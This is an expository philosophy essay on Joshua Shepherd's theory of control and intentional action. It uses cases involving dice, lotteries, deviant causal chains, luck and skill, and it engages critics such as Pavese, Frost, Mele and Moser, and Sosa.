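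How easy the target is to achieve also matters. Sarah Paul, the other critic in Frost and colleagues, points out that spilling a drink is very easy, so a single tremor might usually be enough. Shepherd agrees that, on his account, the success is non-deviant if it really is that easy and the plan specifies no particular way of achieving it.

Frost also objects that Shepherd moves past the problem of deviance without solving it, because he doesn't say what about causation itself makes some causal chains deviant. Some philosophers do look for the answer there. Rowland Stout, for example, thinks that an action is the working of a particular mechanism, and that a deviant chain would belong to a different mechanism. Shepherd replies that many actions need several mechanisms to work together, and deviance can arise where they have to be coordinated. He doubts that non-deviant causation has any special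 ingredient, and is content to say that seeing how to move past the problem is the way to solve it.

### What changed between 2014 and 2021

Shepherd's earlier definition, from 2014, compared the occasion with a well-selected set that contained it, but didn't require anyone to build that set outward from the occasion. It was therefore unclear how the definition applied to a case like Tormund's. It also required the behaviour to come about by the pathways "normally responsible" for the agent's successes. That condition concerns the share of successes that come by a pathway, whereas clause (b) of the 2021 version concerns how often the agent's behaviour succeeds when it takes that pathway.

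Both versions count the philosopher's tremor as deviant, since it produces only 4 of his 859 successes. But suppose we add ten variations in which his right hand is full, so he reaches with his left and knocks over the glass nine times. The left-handed reach then accounts for only 9 of 868 successes, or about 1 per cent. A reach with so small a share is hard to call "normally responsible", so the 2014 wording may wrongly count it as deviant. The 2021 wording gives the better answer, because the reach works 90 per cent of the time.

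The 2014 test can also be too easy to pass. Frankie's few home runs would presumably all come from the same blind swing, so the swing is normally responsible for his successes. To exclude his home run, the earlier account has to use its other clause, which requires a result within the agent's normal range.

### How much control did the agent exercise?

With non-deviance defined independently, Shepherd can remove the circle from his first definition of the exercise of control. On the 2021 definition, an agent exercises control to degree D on an occasion if and only if:

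- her behaviour matches her plan, or part of it, to degree D;
- the behaviour is within a sufficiently normal range for her across the comprehensive set;
- it came about by pathways that lead to D with sufficient frequency when her behaviour takes them; and
- her plan-state is among its causes.

The degree of control depends on how close the behaviour comes to the plan, and reaching the goal can be a poor guide to that. In the earlier paper, Becky wants her basketball shot to drop through the net without touching anything else. One shot smacks the back of the rim, takes an odd bounce, grazes the top of the backboard and falls in. Another comes closer to her plan but rolls around the rim and out. Shepherd denies that Becky exercised more control over the shot that scored, because an odd bounce explains why it went in, and a deviant bounce shouldn't add to her control.

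A harder case is Dwight, who makes half of his free throws. He takes two shots, making one and hitting the rim with the other. Even the miss involves some control, since the ball got as close as the rim. The shot that went in matches his plan better, so by the definition he seems to have exercised more control over it. The shots may differ in some hidden way, such as a lapse of attention or an awkward release. But suppose the pathways don't differ in any relevant way, and slight random variation, or noise, decided the result. For such cases Shepherd adds the "anti-noise principle", under which a difference in content approximation due to noise makes no difference to how much control the agent exercised. We should therefore usually state the degree of control as a range, as the 2021 book also recommends.

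Because the definition keeps the plan fixed, it doesn't require the sensitivity that Bishop asked for. Shepherd imagines an agent who can carry out her present plan in all sorts of conditions but would fail if the plan changed even slightly. Her position is precarious, but it still seems right to say that she exercises control while she sticks to the plan.

Shepherd also discusses a pair of cases that Erasmus Mayr, a critic of the causal theory, uses against accounts like Bishop's. One man can wiggle his ears, but only in one way, with no choice of speed or direction. Another man can't wiggle his ears, but his intention to do so causes them to wiggle by some deviant route. In both cases, the ears would have stayed still without the intention, and a more specific intention would have made no difference to the movement. Mayr concludes that we can't distinguish the two men by how sensitive the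 movement is to the intention. We can distinguish them by repetition, because the first man will wiggle his ears again when he intends to and the second almost certainly won't.

### Strange success and partial deviance

A reliable way of succeeding can still look like a fluke. Suppose that whenever a basketball player called Kawhi shoots, the ball bounces several times on the rim in ways nobody expects, and then usually drops in. Someone who saw only one of these shots would call it lucky. Shepherd calls this "strange success" and counts it as non-deviant. The bounces may surprise us because we don't know how Kawhi's shots behave. Even if the same bounces would rarely lead to a basket in other circumstances, they usually do in these. He says the same about an archer when a dependable wind blows the arrow off course and a tree knocks it back towards the target.

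This seems right if the bounces are dependable, but one shot or even a short run of shots can't establish that. The verdict also holds only relative to a comprehensive set. If Kawhi's shots drop in only because his home gym has a loose rim, a basket after the same bounces elsewhere may well be deviant.

In partial deviance, most of the plan goes normally but one step succeeds by accident. Suppose a woman driving to work panics at a junction. Her foot slips off the pedal, the car stalls, and it happens to stop at the line. She restarts it and drives the rest of the way without trouble. She didn't control where she stopped, but few people would deny that she drove to work intentionally. Shepherd suspects that an action can be intentional despite some deviance, though he doesn't say how much. We can apply his definition to parts of a plan, so we can at least say which steps the driver controlled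 and which succeeded by luck.

### Five conditions on intentional action

Even a controlled success may not be an intentional action, because an agent can skilfully carry out a hopeless plan and get what she wanted by luck. Shepherd's account of intentional action therefore adds a condition on the plan itself. The account starts from behaviour, which for Shepherd includes anything within the scope of an agent's causal powers, because starting from actions would leave the notion of action unexplained. In slightly simplified wording, J intentionally performs an action A if and only if:

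1. a relevant plan-state of J's, or a package of them, causes J's behaviour;
2. the behaviour comes close enough to a relevant part of the plan;
3. it does so because J exercised control over it;
4. the behaviour comes close enough to the type of action that A belongs to; and
5. J has a good plan, meaning that following it with a certain degree of control is a reliable way of performing that type of action, across the relevant comprehensive set.

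Shepherd illustrates the account with LeBron, who intends to go to Los Angeles and plans to catch a flight from Cleveland. He tells his driver which airport to go to, catches the right flight and arrives in Los Angeles, and he does each of these things intentionally. We can change the story to see what each condition excludes.

Suppose that before LeBron acts on his plan, he falls asleep on a friend's bus, which happens to be going to Los Angeles. His intention played no part in the journey, so he fails the first condition. Now suppose he sets off for the airport but boards the wrong plane and ends up in Boston. His intention caused his behaviour, but the behaviour isn't close enough to his plan to count as carrying it out, so he fails the second condition.

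In one of Shepherd's variations, LeBron names the wrong airport and finds the wrong plane, but strong gusts blow it off course to Los Angeles. He reaches his goal, so his behaviour matches that part of the plan. But it matches because of the wind, and the third condition requires it to match because of his control.

For the fourth condition, Shepherd imagines that LeBron announces his intention to go to Los Angeles, and some plotters drug his milk and carry him there asleep. Shepherd says we might question whether this is a valid way to go there intentionally. A sleeping man also fails the third condition, so a diverted flight is a better test of the fourth. If LeBron catches the right plane but it lands in San Diego and he goes no further, he has carried out much of his plan under control. He intentionally caught a flight, but he didn't go to Los Angeles at all.

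The remaining condition is a good plan. Suppose LeBron wants to go to Los Angeles and believes that every westbound flight from Cleveland goes there, so he plans to board the first one he finds. He does, and the plane happens to be going to Los Angeles. His behaviour matched his plan and he controlled every step, but on most days the same plan would have taken him somewhere else. He intentionally boarded a westbound plane, but he reached Los Angeles by luck.

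The phrase "close enough" leaves some room for disagreement. When Alice mows her lawn, she probably has no separate intention for each step she takes. Shepherd thinks we can call a step intentional if we judge it close enough to her general plan of pushing the mower around. He is firmer about side-effects. A sniper who fires at a soldier may know that the shot will alert the enemy, but alerting them isn't part of his plan, so on this account he doesn't do it intentionally.

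### What makes a plan good?

A good plan in this sense is a reliable way of getting the result, even if it is unwise or unkind. Shepherd uses this condition to replace a requirement about evidence in an earlier account by Alfred Mele and Paul Moser. In their example, Ann works at a concert hall, where she hands blue slips to men from her left pocket and red slips to women from her right, without looking. One slip in her left pocket is white litmus paper, which turns blue when a human hand touches it. Ann is wearing gloves, so the slip turns blue only when she gives it to Harry. Mele and Moser think she gives Harry an appropriate slip by coincidence, because what happened differs so much from what her evidence suggested.

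Shepherd says that evidence matters because misleading evidence leads to bad plans, which succeed less often. But Ann's plan isn't obviously bad. Handing out slips without looking works on most evenings, and even the litmus paper will turn blue in nearly any bare hand. Her success looks like an accident only if the comprehensive set includes variations where her pocket holds a different stray slip, such as a plain white one. Giving someone the wrong piece of paper would then usually fail, and the case would resemble the philosopher's tremor.

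Pavese, in the review *The Shape of Agency by Joshua Shepherd*, argues that intentional action requires knowledge, not just a reliable plan. In one of her examples, Artemis shoots at a papier-mâché statue that looks like a real deer. The arrow goes through the statue and hits a real deer that happens to be standing behind it. Pavese says Artemis doesn't shoot the deer intentionally, because she doesn't know she is shooting one. But the same conclusion seems to follow from Shepherd's account without any appeal to knowledge. If we vary where the real deer is standing, an arrow shot at the statue will usually miss the deer, so the plan isn't a reliable way to shoot one.

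Another of Pavese's examples, from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, is harder for Shepherd. Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes that her smoking annoys him. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way she taps the packet, which she does every time she smokes. Her plan therefore works reliably and by the same route across the variations. It seems to satisfy all five conditions, but Pavese says that Susie doesn't annoy Joe intentionally, because her plan rests on a false belief.

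A false belief about how a plan works can't always have this effect. People relieved their headaches with aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and even those with mistaken theories surely did so intentionally. But they were right that taking the tablet helped, whereas Susie is wrong about which of her actions annoys Joe. Shepherd could insist that she annoys him intentionally anyway. Otherwise, he would have to require that the plan include the step that brings about the result, which reliability alone doesn't guarantee.

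## Is reliable success enough for control, and is it needed?

Shepherd measures control by how often an agent would carry out her plan, which invites two kinds of counterexample. People can succeed almost every time at things they don't seem to control, such as losing a lottery. They can also succeed at something difficult when they were likely to fail, and we still give them credit for it.

### Success that comes too easily

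Shepherd imagines an angel balanced so precariously on the head of a pin that any movement will make it fall. The devil has given the angel a condition that makes its intentions produce completely random movements. The angel intends to fall, without any detailed idea of how, and a random twitch makes it fall. It would fall every time it formed that intention, though perhaps in a million different ways.

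Away from the pin, this angel has little control over what it does. But its behaviour on the pin fits its plan, and the plan always leads to the fall, so the fall is non-deviant on this account. Shepherd accepts this result and says that some plans are easy to carry out. This one is easy partly because it specifies so little. If the angel had planned to fall forwards with its wings folded, it would usually have failed.

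In Frost and colleagues, Sarah Paul worried that the reasoning about spilled drinks would also excuse the standard examples of deviance. Davidson's climber, for example, needs only one tremor to let go of the rope. Paul thinks that however easy success is, the movement could still come about in the right way, because the content of the plan gives the agent a reason for it, or in the wrong way, because the content merely unnerves her. Shepherd replies that this difference must show up somewhere in behaviour. If guidance and nervousness would produce the same results however the circumstances varied, he sees no distinction between them. He also doubts that success is easy in the climber's case as we usually imagine it, because we compare the slip with a more controlled way of letting go, which may have been part of the plan.

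This reply works better for the climber than for the angel. The angel falls by twitching, whereas a healthy angel would fall by leaning. Only leaning would be a response to what the angel intends. On the pin, though, both movements work every time, so we can't tell them apart by their success rates.

### Dice and lotteries

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser discuss a more ordinary case, which they credit to Michael Costa. Mike will win $20 if his next roll of two fair dice is anything except a double six. He plans to roll something else and win the money, and he rolls a seven. Two dice can land in 36 equally likely ways, and only one of them is a double six, so his chance of success was 35/36, or about 97.2 per cent. (Shepherd's book puts it close to 92 per cent, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.)

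Mele and Moser deny that Mike avoided the double six intentionally, because he had no control over which sides landed face up. They call his success "statistically reliable luck", and their analysis of intentional action excludes it by requiring reliable control as well as a reliable method. Shepherd asks what reliable control could be, if it isn't a high rate of success. Some philosophers, including Costa, have suggested that an agent with control can raise her chances of succeeding. Joshua Gert objects that someone might trigger a device with a 92 per cent chance of killing a person. She can't change that chance, but if the victim dies, she has obviously killed him intentionally.

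Shepherd mainly defends his view by comparing Mike with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws. Nash might blame himself for some of his misses, because he could have taken a deep breath or concentrated harder. Other times he does everything he can and still misses, but we don't conclude that he lacks control over the shots that go in. Shepherd thinks Mike's situation is similar, even though the dice have fixed odds and Mike can't see what determines how they land or intervene once they are rolling. Most intentional actions have parts like this, and Shepherd says we should accept that. He admits that his verdict on Mike is unintuitive.

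In her review, *The Shape of Agency by Joshua Shepherd*, Pavese argues that Shepherd's account counts too much as control. Her example is Alvin, who has to buy a ticket in his father-in-law's lottery but doesn't want to win. He is confident that he will lose, and he does. His plan helps cause him to buy a losing ticket, and he would lose in nearly all similar circumstances, so on Shepherd's account he controlled the loss. But Pavese says that if we have any firm intuition about control, it is that nobody controls the result of a fair lottery. The same problem arises for any very likely event that an agent wants and helps to bring about. She agrees that we shouldn't require Nash to be perfect, but points out that reliability might be necessary for control without being enough.

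Pavese considers the reply that people can plan only actions, and that losing a lottery isn't an action. She thinks Shepherd can't give this reply, because treating planning as something agents do would worsen the regress of plans for planning. That regress seems answerable, since an agent can acquire a plan-state without planning to. The bigger obstacle is that Shepherd uses control to explain what an action is, so he can't use a prior notion of action to decide which plans count.

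Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, tested the intuition about lotteries by giving a similar story to people recruited online. Alvin has to enter his company's Christmas lottery, but the prize is a cruise and he hates cruises. He picks one number out of a million and loses. The 78 people who read this version rated their agreement that he intentionally lost, on a scale from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree). Their average was 2.14, almost neutral, and their answers varied widely. Another 79 people read a version in which Alvin knows that the chief executive has rigged the draw and knows which number will win. Their average was 43.65.

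The study was about intentional action, not control, but it suggests that many people find the fair lottery a less clear case than Pavese does. Pavese and colleagues explain the gap between the two averages by what Alvin knows. But the lotteries also differ in that Alvin could have won the rigged one if he had wanted to, by picking the winning number, whereas he would almost certainly have lost the fair one whatever he wanted.

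### Would a different intention have made a difference?

Bishop's sensitivity test requires that a different intention would have led to different behaviour, across a wide enough range of intentions. Christopher Peacocke proposed a stricter version, in which each difference in what the agent intends corresponds to a distinct difference in what she does. For example, if she had intended to raise her hand one centimetre higher, it would have gone one centimetre higher.

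Few people's bodies are that precise. Mayr illustrates this with an example from Scott Sehon, another critic of the causal theory. A baseball pitcher intends to move his arm at 70 miles per hour and does so. He might have moved it at the same speed if he had intended 69 or 71, but he still moved it intentionally. Shepherd thinks this is a good objection to Peacocke's account but not to his own, on which control depends only on how often the pitcher gets close enough to the speed he intends. We can describe the pitcher's control with a range of speeds. Bishop can give a similar answer, because the pitcher would surely have moved his arm differently if he had intended to lob the ball.

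Mayr anticipates this retreat to a looser match between intention and behaviour. He says it abandons the idea behind Peacocke's test and still can't deal with abilities that are simply on or off. He therefore compares the ear-wiggler with the man whose ears move by a deviant route, whose movements are just as sensitive to his intentions. If Shepherd is right that only the ear-wiggler could do it again, sensitivity isn't enough for control, and we also need to know about repeated success.

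Sensitivity does better with dice and lotteries. If Mike had wanted a double six, he would have thrown the same dice and still failed to get one 35 times in 36. We can compare this with Nash, assuming that he could miss on purpose nearly every time, and with the Alvin who picks one number in a million.

| Result | How often it happens when the agent intends it | How often it happens when the agent intends the opposite |
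|---|---|---|
| Nash scores | 92% | Close to 0% |
| Mike avoids a double six | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Alvin loses the lottery | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

The comparison between Nash and Mike therefore leaves out how much each can influence the outcome. Both face some chance that they can't remove, but Nash determines whether the ball goes towards the basket, while Mike has no such influence over the dice. Chance alone doesn't take control away. In a case from Mele that Shepherd retells, Sol has to press either Q or P on a keyboard, and a randomiser sometimes stops the key from going all the way down. Sol lacks complete control, but when a key goes down, it is the one he chose. The angel is more like Mike, at least if an intention to stay on the pin would also have made it twitch.

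But the answer depends on which alternatives we consider. Mike could have declined to roll and Alvin could have refused to buy a ticket, and then neither result would have happened. When the alternative is not acting at all, their successes are as sensitive to their intentions as the ear-wiggler's. So we can't just loosen the test until the ear-wiggler passes, because Mike would then pass too.

It seems better to say which alternatives the agent has control between. The ear-wiggler controls whether his ears move or stay still. Mike controls whether he rolls, but not whether he gets a double six or something else. This fits Pavese's remark that we have no control over a lottery result beyond buying a ticket. It also explains why Gert's killer seems so different from Mike, although neither can change the odds. She largely settles whether her victim dies or lives by triggering the device or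 leaving it alone.

Ordinary judgments seem to follow this pattern. Quillien, in *Luck and intentional action*, describes an experiment by Ericson and colleagues (2023) in which Billy and Suzy each want a pink gumball and get one from a machine that contains mostly pink gumballs. Billy has no other machine to use, but Suzy could have chosen one with mostly grey gumballs. Although their odds of success are the same, people were more likely to say that Suzy got a pink gumball intentionally. Quillien points out that if Billy had wanted a grey gumball, he would have used the same machine and probably got a pink one anyway.

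Shepherd agrees that Bishop's test captures something important, which he describes as control over several plans instead of one. His own measure keeps the plan fixed, so it can't show what would have happened under an opposing plan. We could keep his measure and report the second rate alongside it, as in the table, but that rate should count only what the agent's own movement would bring about. Suppose a prankster is waiting to knock over the glass if the philosopher doesn't. The glass will fall whatever the philosopher intends, yet if he reaches out steadily and knocks it over, he surely controls what he did. If he intended to leave the glass standing, his own movement would hardly ever knock it over. Mike's own throw, however, would nearly always avoid a double six even if he intended to roll one.

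### Success against the odds

Mike succeeds about 97 per cent of the time without seeming to control the result, but many successes that we readily credit to the agent are much less reliable. *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (Shepherd and Carter 2022) collects examples, mainly to argue that people can do something intentionally without knowing they are doing it. In 2003, the baseball player Albert Pujols got a hit in 35.9 per cent of his official turns at bat, when the major league average was 26.3 per cent. It would be strange to say that one of the best hitters in the game never got a hit intentionally. Professional golfers sink a 12-foot putt only about 30 per cent of the time. Beth tries to crack eggs without spilling any down the side of the bowl, and often fails.

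These cases would refute a theory that required success most of the time, but Shepherd's requires only "sufficient" frequency, and what is sufficient seems to depend on the task. Shepherd and Carter observe that someone who falls off a bicycle on four rides out of ten can't really ride one, whereas a baseball player can be a competent batter without getting a hit six times out of ten. They say that control reduces luck, which suggests comparing an agent's success rate with that of less capable people. Pujols does well on that comparison, but Mike doesn't, because anyone who can throw dice will do as well as he does.

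Cases where success is very rare are harder to judge. Shepherd and Carter think the greatest hitter of all time could hit a home run intentionally, even though Mark McGwire, who hit them more often than any other major-league player, did so only about once in every eleven turns at bat. They are reluctant to say the same about a golfer's hole-in-one, which even a professional gets only about once in 3,000 attempts. They don't propose a cut-off between the two rates.

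Shepherd's book considers an agent who succeeds 4 per cent of the time. If her successes come about by a different route from her failures, we should calculate a separate success rate for each route. If they come about in the same way, he counts both as non-deviant. This fits his anti-noise principle, under which random variation can't give the agent more control on a hit than on a miss. She controls her attempt, but whether it succeeds is mostly a matter of luck, and sometimes the best anyone can do is put herself in a position to succeed.

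### The carbon copier

Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes because he intends to make ten legible carbon copies, though he isn't at all confident that he is succeeding. Davidson thought that if the man is in fact producing ten legible copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally. Shepherd and Carter report that some philosophers disagree because they think the success is too lucky. Michael Thompson compares writing on the page to buying a lottery ticket, and Will Small compares the man to an untrained runner who tries to run a four-minute mile.

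But Davidson says only that the copier lacks confidence, which doesn't tell us how reliable he is. If pressing that hard produces ten legible copies nine times out of ten, he has plenty of control and is just too pessimistic. People's judgments about a similar case support this. Quillien describes a study by Mele and Cushman about Earl, an excellent bowler who wrongly believes that the pins are made of stone. Earl thinks he has almost no chance of knocking them down, but they are ordinary pins and he does it easily. Most people said he knocked them down intentionally.

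If the copier's method rarely works, Thompson and Small have a better case. Even then, his control depends on what counts as success. He might produce ten legible copies only occasionally but at least eight nearly every time, and he would then have good control by the standard of eight. Shepherd and Carter complain that the example gives too little detail about the copier's control, so they replace him with Pujols.

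The argument about luck matters to defenders of Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that anyone acting intentionally knows what she is doing. The copier looks like a counterexample. In *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, Kirley argues that a recent attempt to deal with such cases fails because it distinguishes intentional success from mere luck in an untenable way.

### The clumsy shot and the unsteady gunman

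Shepherd opens his discussion of deviance with his last school basketball game. With little time left and Shepherd's team one point ahead, a nervous opponent jumped with his back to the basket and flipped the ball upwards. It rolled slowly onto the rim, spun strangely and dropped in. Shepherd likes to think of this as a case of double deviance, in which nerves produced the shot and the spin then corrected the shot. He denies that his opponent scored intentionally.

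Kim Frost, in Frost and colleagues, suspects that he did. The shot was clumsy and would have missed in most replays, but it was no accident that the ball went towards the basket, because the player knew where the basket was and threw it there. Frost also argues that Shepherd can't call the shot a rare success, because he treats rare successes as non-deviant. Shepherd replies that people can exercise some control even when they act clumsily. He allows that the player did *something* intentionally, but says the player had too little control over whether he scored.

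That seems a reasonable way to divide up the shot, but Frost has a harder case. A man with late-stage Parkinson's disease wants to kill someone. He fires blindly and spasmodically into a dark room where he hopes his victim is, and happens to hit him. Such a shot would nearly always miss, but it is hard to deny that he murdered his victim intentionally. Frost concludes that someone may cause a result "in the right way" without much control over it. If so, Shepherd is wrong to explain intentional action in terms of control.

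Shepherd answers that moral judgments shouldn't guide a theory of intentional action. The gunman may be fully responsible for the death, but people might sometimes be responsible for outcomes they didn't bring about intentionally. There is some evidence that morality does affect judgments about whether an action is intentional. In an experiment by Quillien, 198 participants judged cases in which an expert or novice marksman hit either a bull's-eye or the aunt whose money he wanted to inherit. The novice's hand slipped and his shot went wild, but the bullet hit the target anyway. Participants generally thought the novice's success was less intentional than the expert's, but the gap was smaller when the target was the aunt. Quillien notes that an aunt may also seem easier to hit than a bull's-eye, so morality may not be the whole explanation.

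When success is unlikely, people can also make opposite judgments about two results in the same story. In another of Quillien's experiments, Joan pulls a lever that shoots an arrow down one of ten paths at random, and Bill is standing at the end of path eight. The arrow goes down path eight and kills him. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave an average of 6.01 to the statement that Joan killed Bill intentionally. A separate group gave an average of 2.62 to the statement that she intentionally made the arrow go down path eight. The two results were equally likely, because Bill would die if and only if the arrow took that path.

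This is a version of a puzzle Butler raised in 1978, about a man who rolls a six and a man who kills someone with a revolver that has one live round in its six chambers. *The Butler Problem Revisited* reports that 92.5 per cent of students asked about the killing called it intentional, while 90 per cent of those asked about an ordinary dice game denied that the player rolled a six intentionally.

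One explanation, which Quillien attributes to Blumberg and Hawthorne, is that people compare each outcome with different alternatives. They compare Bill's death with his survival, and pulling the lever made death much more likely, whereas they compare path eight with the other nine paths, none of which the lever favoured. The gunman's case looks much the same as Bill's death. His victim would have lived if he hadn't fired, so the death depended on his intention, even though firing would rarely have worked. Mike, by contrast, succeeds reliably, but a different intention wouldn't have changed how the dice landed.

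We might therefore say that the gunman killed intentionally but had little control over whether he hit his victim. Shepherd's theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a sufficient degree of control for intentional action. Someone who accepts his account of control but thinks the gunman acted intentionally would have to drop or weaken that requirement.

### Control when conditions are good

A person's success can also be unreliable because it depends on the right conditions. *From causation to conscious control* (Asma, 2023) describes a student who can give a great presentation only in favourable circumstances. Asma thinks the student can still be in control in those circumstances. Experts depend on their circumstances too, since nobody could hit a home run without a good bat and ball. Asma takes this to count against Shepherd, who seems to her to treat control as something an agent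 has regardless of the circumstances.

Shepherd doesn't quite say that, because in his account every degree of control is relative to a set of circumstances. The student may have excellent control in a quiet room with working equipment and very little in front of a noisy audience. To judge one talk, we would start with the actual conditions and include variations on them, so if the projector worked and the audience was friendly, most of the variations will be favourable too. Asma and Shepherd may therefore agree about the student, unless they disagree about how easily the conditions could have been worse.

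Such disagreements can reverse the verdict. The blog post *Ability, control, and chance* describes a machine that fires a dart in a seemingly random direction when Bob presses a button. A computer calculates the direction from the machine's exact internal state, which at this moment would send the dart into the bull's-eye. The post says that Bob can hit the bull's-eye by pressing the button, even though he would miss in almost all similar situations. It also says that Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, though only under very specific conditions and with little control over running at exactly that speed.

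In this weak sense, being able to do something requires neither reliability nor control. This ability resembles what Shepherd calls causal potency, which even Frankie had when he hit his home run with his eyes shut. Whether Bob also has control depends on whether we hold the machine's present internal state fixed across the set of circumstances. He hits the bull's-eye every time if that state is fixed, but hardly ever if it varies. We could reasonably include the state in Shepherd's snapshot of the occasion or count it among the things that vary.

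The post also considers a truly random machine, whose present state doesn't settle where the dart will go. The post leaves open whether Bob can hit the bull's-eye with that machine. The question of control is easier here because there is no hidden state to hold fixed, so Bob's success rate is low however much detail we put into the snapshot.

### Does "reliable" already mean "purposeful"?

Sehon objects to the whole approach by criticizing Aguilar, who defines reliability as a capacity of a process or system "to satisfy a given goal". Sehon suspects that the word "reliable" brings in the idea of purpose, which a causal theory of action is supposed to explain. On his reading, Aguilar's condition concerns what the agent would have done in other circumstances, perhaps even with different mental states. Calling her reliable would then mean that she would have acted on her reasons in those circumstances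 too, which already describes her as pursuing ends.

Shepherd thinks this misreads Aguilar, who was writing about the mechanism that produces an action. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to his own account, because he keeps the plan-state fixed and counts how often it leads to matching behaviour. He needs no claim about what the agent would do if she had other reasons.

The reply seems right as far as it goes. We need to know what the agent intends before we can say what counts as success, so a goal does enter the calculation. But we can count how many arrows land within an inch of a mark without assuming that any of them was aimed at it. The causal theory already allows that intentions represent goals, and it aims to explain what it takes to act on those intentions.

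If we added Bishop's test to deal with dice and lotteries, we would have to vary the intention after all, and Sehon's objection could apply again. We still wouldn't need to ask whether the agent responds well to reasons, because we would only be replacing one intention with another and counting the results again.

### Intuitions and circumstances

The disputes over Mike, Alvin, the angel and the gunman depend mainly on intuition. Shepherd and his critics can agree on every success rate in these cases and still disagree about whether the agent was in control or acted intentionally, and more detail about the circumstances wouldn't settle the disagreement. The second rate, for an agent who intends the opposite, at least identifies what Pavese finds missing in Alvin's case, but someone could accept that and still not use the word "control" her way.

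The carbon copier, the nervous student and Bob's first dart machine are different, because people with the same intuitions could still reach opposite verdicts by considering different circumstances. To agree on a verdict, they would first have to agree on how often the copier's method works, how easily the student's audience could have been hostile, and whether the machine's internal state should vary.

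## Does control rest on skill or knowledge?

An agent's success rate does not explain why she succeeds. Some philosophers think the explanation is skill, and others think it is knowledge of what she is doing. The disagreement matters for agents who succeed reliably without understanding how, because they may not count as being in control if control requires knowledge. Shepherd explains skill in terms of control. He thinks that knowledge often helps, but that an agent can have control, and even skill, without it.

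### Fish's bad plans

Shepherd imagines a basketball player called Fish, who can carry out any move he plans. If he means to fake right, wait for his opponent to lean that way and then go left, he does that, and he can do it again when conditions change. His plans are bad, though. The moves look impressive but rarely help his team, so his coaches may prefer players with slightly less control and better plans.

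Skill at something as complex as basketball takes both control over one's behaviour and the ability to form plans that work. On Shepherd's definition, an agent is skilled at a domain if she succeeds often enough by that domain's standards, and does so because she is good at making plans and has control in carrying them out. Whether a plan is good depends on who has to carry it out, so a plan that would work only for someone faster or stronger than the planner doesn't add to the planner's own skill.

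A domain is an area of action such as chess, surgery or parenting. Every domain has at least one ideal of success. Most also have several goals, some more important than others, and limits on which circumstances can arise and what people may do. In basketball, scoring matters more than crisp bounce passes, so players should practise shooting more than bounce passing. People can also disagree about which domain matters. Pete Maravich became famous for his tricks with the ball. When he was a boy, he was already so good at them that the coach John Wooden asked whether he wouldn't be better off learning footwork for defence. Maravich's father replied that Pete would be the first million-dollar professional. Wooden was thinking about winning games, but crowds also pay to see impressive tricks.

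Shepherd measures skill along three dimensions. Height is how often the agent achieves the domain's goals. Breadth is how many of the goals she can achieve at a given rate, and depth is the range of circumstances in which she can keep this up. Invented success rates for two tennis players can illustrate these dimensions.

| Player | Forehand on clay | Backhand on clay | Forehand on grass | Backhand on grass | Simple average |
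|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| Rosa | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Ana has great height at one goal on one surface, but Rosa has more breadth and depth. Rosa has the higher simple average, but Shepherd allows more weight for central goals and common circumstances. If forehands on clay get 70 per cent of the weight and the other columns 10 per cent each, Ana scores 76 and Rosa still scores 65. Where people reasonably disagree about which goals are central, there may be no fact about who is more skilled.

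Shepherd also counts natural gifts as part of skill. His example is El Oso, a boxer who is eight feet tall and weighs 575 pounds. El Oso is slow and inaccurate, but he has won all 57 of his fights by knockout. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson say that strength is not part of skill, though great strength may win a fight for someone who lacks skill at boxing. Shepherd replies that El Oso has "skill for free", while most boxers have to get theirs by practice. He admits that this departs from normal usage, but little about control depends on the word, because El Oso can win repeatedly because of how he fights whether or not we call that skill.

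Pavese objects that a facility at making plans is presumably a skill too, so by Shepherd's definition it would require a further facility at planning how to plan, and so on. This resembles her earlier regress about planning, and a similar answer seems available. The facility could just be a disposition to come up with good plans, which the agent can exercise without first planning to.

### Skill that beats chance

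For Mele and Moser, skill is part of what makes an action intentional. In slightly simplified wording, their analysis says that an agent does A intentionally if and only if:

1. she does A, and her doing it is an action;
2. she suitably follows a plan that is part of an intention of hers;
3. either the way she does A is close to what her evidence indicated, or it manifests a suitably reliable skill at doing A in that way; and
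4. her route is a suitably reliable means of doing A, and this depends appropriately on her having reliable control over whether she succeeds.

They say that someone has some skill at doing A in a certain manner if, given the intention and a suitable situation, she is more likely to do it than she would be by chance alone. Nobody is skilled at rolling non-doubles with a pair of fair dice, because anyone who throws them has a five in six chance of doing so.

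This comparison with chance adds usefully to a plain success rate, but outside games of chance we need a way to set the baseline. We could ask how often random movements would produce the result. A dart thrown at random would almost never hit the bullseye, so even Bill's 11 per cent would show some skill. The angel on the pin would show none, since it falls by moving at random.

The analysis explains little about control, though, because its last condition already mentions reliable control. Its first condition likewise takes the notion of action for granted. Shepherd keeps much of the structure but uses his own account of control to explain what it is to follow a plan, have a reliable skill and take a reliable route. In doing so he gives up the contrast between control and chance, so he has to accept that Mike controls his dice roll.

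### The archer and the wind

Ernest Sosa thinks an agent acts intentionally when her success manifests her competence, and he divides a complete competence into skill, shape and situation. A good driver keeps her skill while she is asleep, but she isn't in the right shape to use it. If her car won't start or the roads are impassable, she is in the wrong situation. Shepherd finds this close to his own view, but he objects to treating skill as separate from all circumstances, because we must have some set of circumstances in mind to say what an agent is disposed to do.

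The two views differ on a case that Shepherd adapts from Sosa, in which a wind blows an archer's arrow off course and a tree knocks it back. The archer, Robin, knows where the target is, but he can't see the wind or the tree because they are round a bend. He is skilled and in good shape, and the arrow would have missed if he had released it badly. But Sosa says of a similar shot that the success doesn't come from the archer's competence in the right way, because lucky gusts helped.

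Causal theorists have been trying to replace the phrase "in the right way". Sosa tries to replace it with manifestation, which he treats as a primitive relation that we can recognise by intuition but can't define. He compares the archer's success to the breaking of a fragile glass. Suppose the glass is about to hit the floor when it is shattered by a ray powerful enough to shatter an iron dumbbell. The glass is fragile and it breaks, but its breaking doesn't manifest its fragility.

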